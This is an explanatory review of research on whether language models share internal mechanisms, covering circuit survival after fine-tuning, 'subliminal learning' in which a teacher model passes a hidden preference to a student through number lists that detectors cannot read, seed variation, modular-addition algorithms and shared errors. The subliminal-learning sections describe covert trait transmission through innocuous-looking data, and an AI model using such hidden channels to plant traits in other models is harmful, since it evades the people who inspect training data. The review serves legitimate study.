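- *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it. Circuits moved between base and chat models worked much better than random ones, but less reliably than circuits moved between versions of the task within one model.
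- *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) picked out the 200 individual neurons most involved in each of three tasks. Base and chat models shared only 8–29% of them, although the neurons remained concentrated in the same late layers.

The last result is not strong evidence of near-complete replacement, because two random sets of 200 neurons from those layers would share only a few. The top 200 can also change a lot if many neurons have almost equal scores. As in animals, whether a mechanism is conserved depends on the level of comparison, and a model can replace many neurons but keep the broader pathway.

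The type of training also affects how much of a base model's circuit survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for good ones. When each model performed best on the new task, the one trained by reinforcement learning had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit.

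A mechanism can also survive after the behaviour it produced has gone. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which training on pairs of better and worse answers taught a model to bypass an ability from pretraining without removing it. Someone who tested only the model's outputs would think the mechanism had disappeared.

Together, these studies make a base model a good place to start looking for a mechanism in its chat version. They don't show how often mechanisms are lost, because researchers chose mechanisms that interested them and measured survival in different ways. They also mostly cover one step of descent, from a base model to its chat version.

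### A preference passed on through numbers

Shared weights may also affect how two descendants of the same parent respond to new training. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than before. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. It did not occur when the student came from a different base model.

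*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud's team could not detect the preference in the numbers, even by asking other language models to look for it. Shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect. This suggested that the signal was meaningful only to a model with the teacher's weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why shared weights should help. A simplified version starts with a teacher and a student that have identical weights. Some training gives the teacher a new trait by changing its weights slightly, by an amount Δ_T. On any given input, the teacher's outputs then change by about *J*Δ_T, where *J* is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. The student still has the original weights, so the same table describes its outputs. If it takes one small training step to bring its outputs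 closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

Δ_S = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖*J*Δ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. Unless the teacher's change has no effect on those inputs, the student moves partly in the same direction and picks up some of the trait. A student with different weights has a different table, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer, though it could still happen.

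The theorem covers only one small step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, repeating another of Cloud's experiments. The teacher had some extra outputs that did not stand for any digit, and the student learned to imitate only those. It still came to recognise digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's training pushed it towards recognising digits on 78% of the steps. The average push was very weak, with a similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, but its effect evidently accumulated over many steps.

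### Which shared properties matter

Two copies of the same model share their original random weights, training data, data order and architecture. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied these properties separately, working mainly with versions of EleutherAI's Pythia-160M and of OLMo-1B, a larger model. They fine-tuned teacher models to prefer an animal and trained student models on 10,000 number sequences from each teacher. They then measured the probability the student assigned to that animal as the next word in sentences such as "My favorite animal species is the". They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

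They tried many training settings and counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control for the same pair of models did. The table shows the share of successful runs and their median gain, in percentage points above the matching control.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: successful runs | Pythia: median gain in successes | OLMo: successful runs | OLMo: median gain in successes |
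|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order only (Pythia) or body of text only (OLMo) | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Model pairs labeled "Neither" are still related, because the two models in every row have the same architecture, and all the Pythia models in the table trained on the Pile. The success rates are well above chance, which is at most about 2–6% depending on the row.

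The medians cover only the successful runs. In every row except the first, fewer than half the runs succeeded, so a typical run did not beat the best control. The mix of animals among the successes also varies between groups, which makes the medians hard to compare. In Pythia, preferences for dogs spread more strongly than the others, and dogs make up 52% of the successes when models share only the data order but 19% when they share neither property. The overall median is higher for sharing only the data order (1.9 points against 0.8), but among dogs alone it is lower (3.3 against 5.6).

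Tang and colleagues compared average gains over matched runs, including the failures. In Pythia, students from the teacher's own base model gained 32 points more than students that shared only its initialization. The students that shared only the initialization gained about 2 points more than those that shared neither initialization nor data order. Sharing only the data order did not help. In OLMo, students from the teacher's own base model gained 8 to 9 points more than the other three groups, which did not differ detectably from one another. Sharing an initialization may have helped only in Pythia because the Pythia models then trained on the same text in a different order, whereas the OLMo models trained on different text.

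Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes (18% of runs succeeded) and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures (14%). So a student is far more likely to acquire the preference, and acquires much more of it, if it starts from the teacher's trained weights. But transfer does not require the same initialization, data order, training text, size or architecture. It may still require a similar tokenizer, because Pythia and OLMo split text into tokens in a similar way.

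In Tang and colleagues' study, closely repeating a model's training did not have the same effect as copying its trained weights. They discovered that some published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different random weights, had started from the same ones, so they trained new models. They also retrained the original Pythia-160M with the same initialization, data order and settings, but on different hardware, which can introduce tiny numerical differences that accumulate during training. Preferences passed between the original and this rerun only about as well as between models that shared just an initialization.

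The result was different when the student wrote ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The bear preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and starting from the same model was no consistent advantage. But this training reveals the trait more directly, because the probabilities include the teacher's unusually high value for the word "bear". Removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced transfer, which remained above zero between copies of one model but almost vanished from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Shared weights seem to matter most when the data do not reveal the trait directly.

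Most of the experiments tested preferences for animals in very small models. The largest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial model.

### What a shared trait shows about mechanism

Subliminal learning is evidence that two models have something in common internally, because a student can pick up its teacher's preference for owls from numbers only if its weights connect owls and numbers somewhat as the teacher's do. This doesn't establish that both models produce the preference by the same mechanism. In Cloud's main experiment, the mechanisms can't be exactly the same, because the teacher follows an instruction in its prompt and the student has no such instruction.

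Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher and student still have the same internal state after that point. They measured how the instruction shifts the teacher's activations and found that fine-tuning on the numbers shifts the student's in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model gave it the preference, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. Preferences for animals whose direction could not steer the original model, such as the giraffe, did not pass to students either. Their account also explains why the effect is weaker between different models, which represent the same animal by different directions.

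*Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports this account for teachers that researchers steered directly rather than instructed. The student's shift was strongest around the layers where they had steered the teacher. But Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, how well a teacher's direction steers the model barely predicted transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

Hadley and Gultepe compared students of both kinds of teacher. The students had acquired similar preferences, but only those of steered teachers had a shift that resembled the steering vector. If this result holds, students that start from identical weights can share a trait but differ in mechanism. This seems to contradict Blank's results, but the two teams used different models and measures. Blank's team compared the student with the shift that the instruction caused in its teacher, while Hadley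 and Gultepe used a direction taken from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", so a student could match the first without matching the second.

Hadley and Gultepe think the numbers carry the preference through accidental connections in the weights, not through meaningful associations such as cats having nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights before copying it to make the teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations and create more accidental ones. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Accidental connections would differ between separately trained models, which explains the advantage of shared weights well but does not easily explain why some transfer occurs between Pythia and OLMo. Part of that transfer may depend on simpler patterns. Artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher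 used each number produced 40–92% of the original effect between copies of Pythia and 5–36% between copies of OLMo.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They found that the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights in the usual way. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% when the test used the same opening instruction as its training, but in only 13% without that instruction. However, *Subliminal Steering* and Tang's team both produced the effect without LoRA, Tang's team by using a simpler training algorithm. LoRA therefore makes the effect easier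 to produce but is not its only cause.

These accounts are partly compatible, since accidental connections could explain how the numbers carry the signal, and a steering vector could describe what the student learns from it. None of them requires the student to copy the teacher's preference exactly, and often the student doesn't. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, ranked 30 possible answers by how much the student's preference for each increased. In 75% of their tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

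In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some student models on numbers from a teacher model that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, those students named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. They had apparently learned to think of cats rather than to dislike them. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

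A student can also retain a trait internally without showing it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed a preference for owls down ten generations of students. With an empty opening instruction, the tenth generation no longer showed the preference. The researchers then measured how those students' activations differed from the original model's. When they added that difference to the original model, it began to name owls. Steering a model this way can amplify a weak signal, so the students may have kept only a trace of the preference, but a test of their answers alone would have missed it.

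## Whether shared architecture and data are enough without copied weights

Researchers can test how much shared architecture and data alone make models alike by training one architecture several times on the same data and changing only the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. If a mechanism differs even between these runs, there is little reason to expect it in another company's model.

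### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A well-known early experiment varied even less between models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an older language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and the initial weights of a small final layer that produces the answer.

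Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the kind used in training, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences in which word order matters. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. Accuracy on these examples ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, while guessing would have given 50%.

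*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better copies as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence more like a bag of words. McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions fitted the training data about equally well, and that each copy reached one of them by chance. These differences arose despite the copied weights, so separately trained models could presumably differ at least as much.

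van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied runs that started from different random weights. They trained EleutherAI's Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, until they had ten runs of each size. Runs of the same size had almost the same accuracy on standard tests. Only two of the 50 stood out, and in both of them the error had jumped suddenly during training.

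The runs agreed less on individual answers. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%.

Skills also appeared on much the same schedule. In runs of every size, accuracy began to rise after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, about when other researchers had seen induction heads form. This suggests the induction circuit forms regardless of the seed, but van der Wal and colleagues measured the models' skills and the information in their activations, not their circuits.

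### Two ways to add on a clock

Whole mechanisms are easiest to compare in tasks small enough for researchers to understand completely. Researchers often use modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on circles, and most of these used one of two algorithms.

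The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it relies on the identity

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and a similar one for the sine. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

The "pizza" algorithm uses the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre of the clock, from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. So does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock, such as 6 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The areas nearest each line look like slices of pizza.

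The two algorithms give a possible answer *c* different scores:

- Clock: cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)
- Pizza: |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so a pizza network's score for the right answer should stand out less when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. For numbers directly opposite each other, the factor is zero. The midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 4 and 10 are both at the centre, so they can't show that the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 2. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network was right only 33% of the time when restricted to a single circle, but made no errors with all of them. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each of its main circles,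 compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues changed which algorithm a network learned by slightly changing its architecture. They blended ordinary attention with a fixed version that always gives both numbers equal weight. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched to the clock. This is probably because attention can multiply, as the clock requires, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers compute easily. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, so testing their answers would not have distinguished them.

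*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including Zhong's. But only 34% of the successful one-layer networks and at most 12% of the deeper ones met Zhong's strict test for a circle. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong's team left most of those algorithms unexplained.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are really different

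McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two mechanisms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one abstract algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. Similarly, each group of neurons in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one with the most support across the groups.

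In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The networks with ordinary attention formed the same disc of midpoints as those with fixed attention. The team found the disc even in a network that Zhong's team had published as an example of the clock, and they conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. Zhong's evidence for the clock came mainly from the networks' outputs, whereas the later team looked mainly at neurons in the first layer after attention, so both teams could be right about what they measured.

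One of the four designs received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and it formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same kind of solution because flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc. This broad definition makes it easier to find that all the networks share a solution. Biologists face a similar choice with two roundworm species that inherited the same organ but form it with different signals. Whether the mechanism counts as shared depends on what a researcher wants to predict.

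Networks can also share an algorithm but differ in how many neurons carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (November 2026) varied the learning rule, the procedure that turns a network's errors into changes in its weights. Every rule that produced a general solution led to the same circle-based algorithm, and none led to the pizza algorithm. These networks also received the two numbers side by side, so the result fits Moisescu-Pareja's.

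The usual learning rule concentrated the algorithm in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. A modified rule, which gave every neuron an equally strong training signal, spread it over about 254. Changing the random seed made little difference to these numbers. The concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, while the spread-out ones were less impaired when the researchers deleted neurons. So two laboratories that used different learning rules could train the same architecture on the same data, find the same algorithm and still get different results from deleting neurons.

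### Neurons and features that recur

Full-size language models are too complicated to compare in this way, so researchers look for matching parts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one version, they found the highest correlation between its activity and that of any neuron in each other version, measured over 100 million tokens. From this, they subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing the other version's neurons together. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the other four versions, was more than 0.5.

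Only 1.2–1.3% of neurons passed this test in GPT-2 Medium and in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Most of these universal neurons had a clear role. For instance, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts. Gurnee and colleagues chose models with the same architecture and data to create the most favourable conditions for finding universal neurons, so models from different families would probably share fewer.

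Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT-2 Small during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three-quarters, and more than 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. The share depends on the threshold used, and at three-quarters it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

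Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions greatly, whereas switching off all the others changed them very little. If so, the predictions depend mostly on the universal neurons. But the others make up about 94% of the total, and it would be surprising if a model could lose them with so little effect. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

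Two models can have much in common even if few of their neurons match, because a model can spread one feature, such as "this text is about medicine", over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are programs designed to separate a layer's activations into such features. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that these features often matched better between image models and text models than the original activations did. They also compared how language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, represent English words, and found more similarity for common words than for rare ones. They suggest that a model's representation of a word contains less random error the more often the word appeared in training. If so, shared data would be a better guide to how models handle common words than rare ones.

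### Measuring the similarity of whole layers

Researchers can also compare layers without matching neurons or features. They give two models the same *n* inputs and record a layer's activations in each. This produces two tables, X and Y, with one row for each input and one column for each activation. After subtracting every column's average, they can calculate the linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA):

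CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, ignoring overall size and orientation, and 0 if the activations in one layer are uncorrelated with those in the other. If each layer had only one activation, CKA would be the square of the correlation between the two activations.

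Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the inputs closest to each input. For each input, researchers list the others with the most similar activations in each model. If each list has five inputs and three appear on both, the overlap for that input is 0.6. Researchers then average the overlap across all inputs.

CKA can be high even when two layers are unrelated. Bangachev and colleagues note that this happens with tables of independent random numbers if the tables have many columns. For two such tables with *n* rows (inputs) and *p* columns (activations) each, CKA is about *p*/(*p* + *n*). With 800 inputs and 4,096 activations per input, which is common for a model with seven billion weights, CKA would be about 0.84, while the nearest-neighbour overlap would be below 0.01.

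The choice of measure can therefore change a conclusion. More capable models have more similar representations when researchers measure nearest-neighbour overlap, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. But Bangachev and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this trend disappeared for CKA once the researchers accounted for the models' width and depth.

### Agreement between models that have learned nothing

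In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang compared 16 language models from eight families. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token before each answer. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, and 81 of those pairs combine models from different families.

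They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could use the activations to predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They also compared versions of the models with random weights. The last row of the table shows roughly what unrelated random numbers would give.

| Layers compared | CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
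|---|---|---|
| Trained models, earlier layers | 0.875 | – |
| Trained models, later layers | 0.274 | – |
| Trained models, overall | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Independent random numbers (800 × 4,096) | 0.84 | below 0.01 |

The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. The large number of activations could explain the high CKA, but not the nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.592. Usama and Chang attribute the agreement to the architecture. Even with random weights, a transformer passes some information about the earlier words to the last token. Prompts with similar wording therefore tend to produce similar activations there, and different untrained transformers tend to group the same prompts together.

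A high similarity score is therefore not enough to show that two models learned the same mechanism. The score of 0.875 for the earlier layers is hardly higher than the 0.864 for models with no learned mechanisms. The lower score after training also doesn't show that the models share fewer mechanisms, because two models could both acquire an induction circuit while training made their activations less alike in other ways.

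Usama and Chang conclude that models read a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. The low score in the later layers (0.274) supports this, but it is hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the paper also reports for "deep layers". Two models can also have a low CKA when they use the same features but give them different weight.

Another of their tests shows why shared information may not mean a shared mechanism. They trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answers would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than always choosing the more common outcome (62.9%). When they removed the information that such classifiers relied on, the models changed only 1.5% of their answers in one test and 5.5% in another, which suggests that the models made little use of it.

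Overall, the models' activations were more alike on hard problems, which most models got wrong (0.897), than on easy ones, which most got right (0.830). In mathematics, unlike in the other subjects, they were more alike on the easy problems (0.89, against 0.76 on the hard ones). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. But they proposed this after seeing the result, and the modular addition networks show that even simple arithmetic can have more than one solution.

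### Overlap in data and tasks

Comparisons of existing models cannot show whether data or tasks cause the similarity, because these models share so many things at once. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models with the same architecture and controlled how much training data each pair shared. For image classifiers and language models, CKA generally rose as a pair shared more training examples. The trend was less consistent for another kind of image model.

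One experiment varied the task while training both models in each pair on the same images, each of which contained a shape, a digit and a colour. In the pairs with the least in common, one model learned to identify the shape and the other the digit. In other pairs, each model learned to identify two properties, one of which was the same for both, and in the remaining pairs both models learned all three. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike.

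Li and colleagues compared the effects of shared data and shared tasks using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap helps predict the similarity between models. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. This does not show that tasks matter more than data, because the first two figures come from different sets of images and models. Two sets of image classifiers were exceptions, becoming less alike on familiar kinds of images as their data and task overlap increased together. All the models were small, and CKA does not show whether they shared any particular mechanism. Still, these experiments are better evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the overlap themselves.

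### Which mechanisms to expect

Separately trained models are most likely to share a mechanism if their architecture makes it easy to form and they would make many more errors in training without it. The induction circuit is a good candidate because it is small, and ordinary text often repeats names and phrases. Someone who has studied it in GPT-2 can reasonably expect to find it in another large transformer trained on ordinary text, but not in the same heads or made of matching neurons.

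When several solutions do about equally well in training, the seed, the learning rule or a small difference in architecture can determine which one a model learns. Shared architecture and data then poorly predict which algorithm a model uses and how it will behave on examples unlike its training data. They also poorly predict accidental connections in the weights, since in subliminal learning experiments, sharing training text or its order without copied weights gave little or no detectable advantage.

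When researchers don't know how many solutions a task has, they can train several small models with different seeds and count how many develop the mechanism. If all of them do, the seed probably matters little for that architecture and data. But the models all have the same design, so the count would not reveal a change like the one from pizza to clock, which depended on how the attention worked.

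## Common descent or common selection pressure

Two AI models may share a mechanism because they inherited it through copied weights, or because a common selection pressure produced it separately in each. Knowing that the models are related doesn't always show which explanation is right, since they may have acquired the mechanism separately after their lineages split. Biologists have faced the same question about species since Darwin, and their answer depends partly on the kind of feature the species share.

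### Why useless similarities are better evidence of ancestry

Darwin thought that the features most important to an animal's way of life are poor evidence of its ancestry. In *Mutual Affinities of Organic Beings*, a chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he wrote that, as a general rule, the less a part of the body has to do with special habits, the more it matters for classification. He noted that nobody attached any importance to the likeness between a mouse and a shrew, or between a dugong and a whale.

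Sober (2010) argues in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* that the tailbone humans share with monkeys is good evidence of a common ancestor because it is useless to humans. The torpedo shape that sharks and dolphins share is poor evidence because natural selection favours that shape in swimming animals, whatever their ancestry.

Sober and Steel measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that two species both have a trait if they share an ancestor, divided by the probability if they don't. If the trait is equally common either way, the ratio simplifies to

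(probability that a species has the trait if its relative has it) / *p*

where *p* is the share of unrelated species that have the trait.

The same formula applies to AI models. If a relative keeps a trait with probability 0.8 and otherwise has it at the background rate *p*, its total probability of having the trait is 0.8 + 0.2*p*, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/*p* + 0.2.

| Share of unrelated models with the trait | Likelihood ratio in favour of descent | Probability that a relative has it | Probability that an unrelated model has it |
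|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that two models are related. Finding that they share a trait from the first row raises this to about 90%, while a shared trait from the last row leaves it at about 10%. Even ten independent traits from the last row give a combined ratio of only 1.5, so together they are weaker evidence than a single trait that half of all unrelated models have.

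The ratio measures evidence that the models are related. If a researcher already knows they are related, a very common trait they share was probably inherited too. In this example, about 81% of the matches between relatives in the last row occur because the trait was never lost, but the two models would almost certainly have matched anyway.

The usefulness of a shared trait is only a rough guide to how strongly it supports common ancestry. No organism could live without a genetic code, yet Sober and Steel consider the near-universal code strong evidence of common ancestry. Which code an organism has is largely arbitrary, so unrelated organisms would be unlikely to arrive at the same one.

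An induction circuit also has a useful part and an arbitrary part. Having such a circuit helps a large transformer predict ordinary text, so finding one in two models is poor evidence that they are related. The choice of attention head seems to matter much less. Suppose two models have the same architecture with 144 heads, and any head could serve equally well. Unrelated models would then use the same head once in 144 cases, and a match would favour common descent by about 115 to 1. Some layers probably suit the circuit better than others, so the real ratio would be lower.

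Harmful similarities are even stronger evidence of common descent, which is why editors of ancient texts rely on shared copying errors. Suppose a tenth of ancestors have a trait, and the probability that neither lineage has changed is again 0.8. Sober and Steel's equations then give a ratio of about 8 if the trait doesn't affect survival, about 3 if selection strongly favours it, and about 10 if selection works strongly against it.

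Philosophers dispute parts of this account. *Modus Darwin Reconsidered* argues that inferring common ancestry from similarity has serious limitations and that Darwin did not reason this way. Lewens, in *Backwards in Retrospect*, disputes how sharply Sober separates evidence of ancestry from evidence of selection. The arithmetic also depends on assumptions that can fail. Sober and Steel describe a case in which a trait tends to evolve from one ancestral state in the first lineage and from a different state in the second. Two descendants of the same ancestor then rarely both acquire the trait, so sharing it is evidence against common ancestry.

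### Why accurate models make the same mistakes

Shared wrong answers look like a good test of common ancestry in AI models, since no developer wants wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer, so accurate models couldn't score highly just by both being right.

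They then used a regression to estimate how much agreement rises when two models have something in common. The last three rows of the table show these increases.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Average agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Same architecture | +0.08 | not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.05 | +0.14 |

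Kim and colleagues found that two models of average accuracy on the Hugging Face leaderboard chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times as often as chance, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Sharing both a company and an architecture added only about 14 percentage points. On HELM, accuracy affected how often models made the same errors much more than company did. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the more accurate models again had more similar errors.

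These figures don't measure descent directly, because two models can come from the same company or have the same architecture without sharing copied weights. Individual pairs give better evidence. A Llama model that accepts images gave the same wrong answer as the text-only Llama model it was probably based on for 97% of the questions both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the figure was 99.87%, so they differed on only about four questions out of 3,000. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between these two models. Separate training would be very unlikely to produce such a match, but copied weights or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records could explain it.

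Shared errors are poor evidence of ancestry for most other pairs, because some wrong answers are easier to rule out than others. Suppose a question has nine wrong options, and two models can both rule out the same seven. If both answer wrongly and pick at random between the other two, they will agree half the time instead of one time in nine. Two models' errors can therefore match more often because both models are more capable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth.

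Models sometimes appear to share an error because the question is flawed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared the errors of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 666 pairs of models agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but they would be most common among the shared errors of the best models, which make few real errors.

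Models may also agree because they favour the same position in the list of options. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that shuffling the options removed part of one GPT model's apparent confidence. In an exploratory comparison, GPT and Claude models in the two smaller of three size classes still chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, given how often each answer was chosen.

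Shared training data is a third possible explanation. If many web pages repeat a misconception, models from rival companies can all learn it without inheriting weights from one another. Predicting those pages requires learning the misconception, even though it isn't needed to get the right answer. Shared data is therefore also a selection pressure, but only on models trained on that text.

Shared data explains agreement between different companies' models better than descent does, because models can learn from the same data without copying weights. It also explains agreement on falsehoods better than a general pressure to be accurate does. The reason more accurate models agree more is less clear. They may have learned more of the same text, including its mistakes, but the main regression by Kim and colleagues can't test this because it doesn't measure shared training data. The pattern probably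 has several causes, including tempting wrong options and faulty questions.

Because two models may share training data, the background rate in the likelihood ratio has to come from models that match the pair in every relevant way except copied weights. Suppose 1% of all models make a certain mistake, but 60% of those trained on a popular collection of web pages do. If two models both used that collection, finding the mistake in both favours descent by only 1.5 to 1, not the 80 to 1 that the 1% rate would give.

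Models in the same family make similar errors to some extent. When Bradley grouped the 37 models by their errors, Anthropic's models formed one cluster and most Llama models formed another. But Llama 3 70B Instruct differed sharply from every other model, including the base model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning can evidently change a model's errors a great deal, so a lack of shared errors isn't strong evidence that two models are unrelated.

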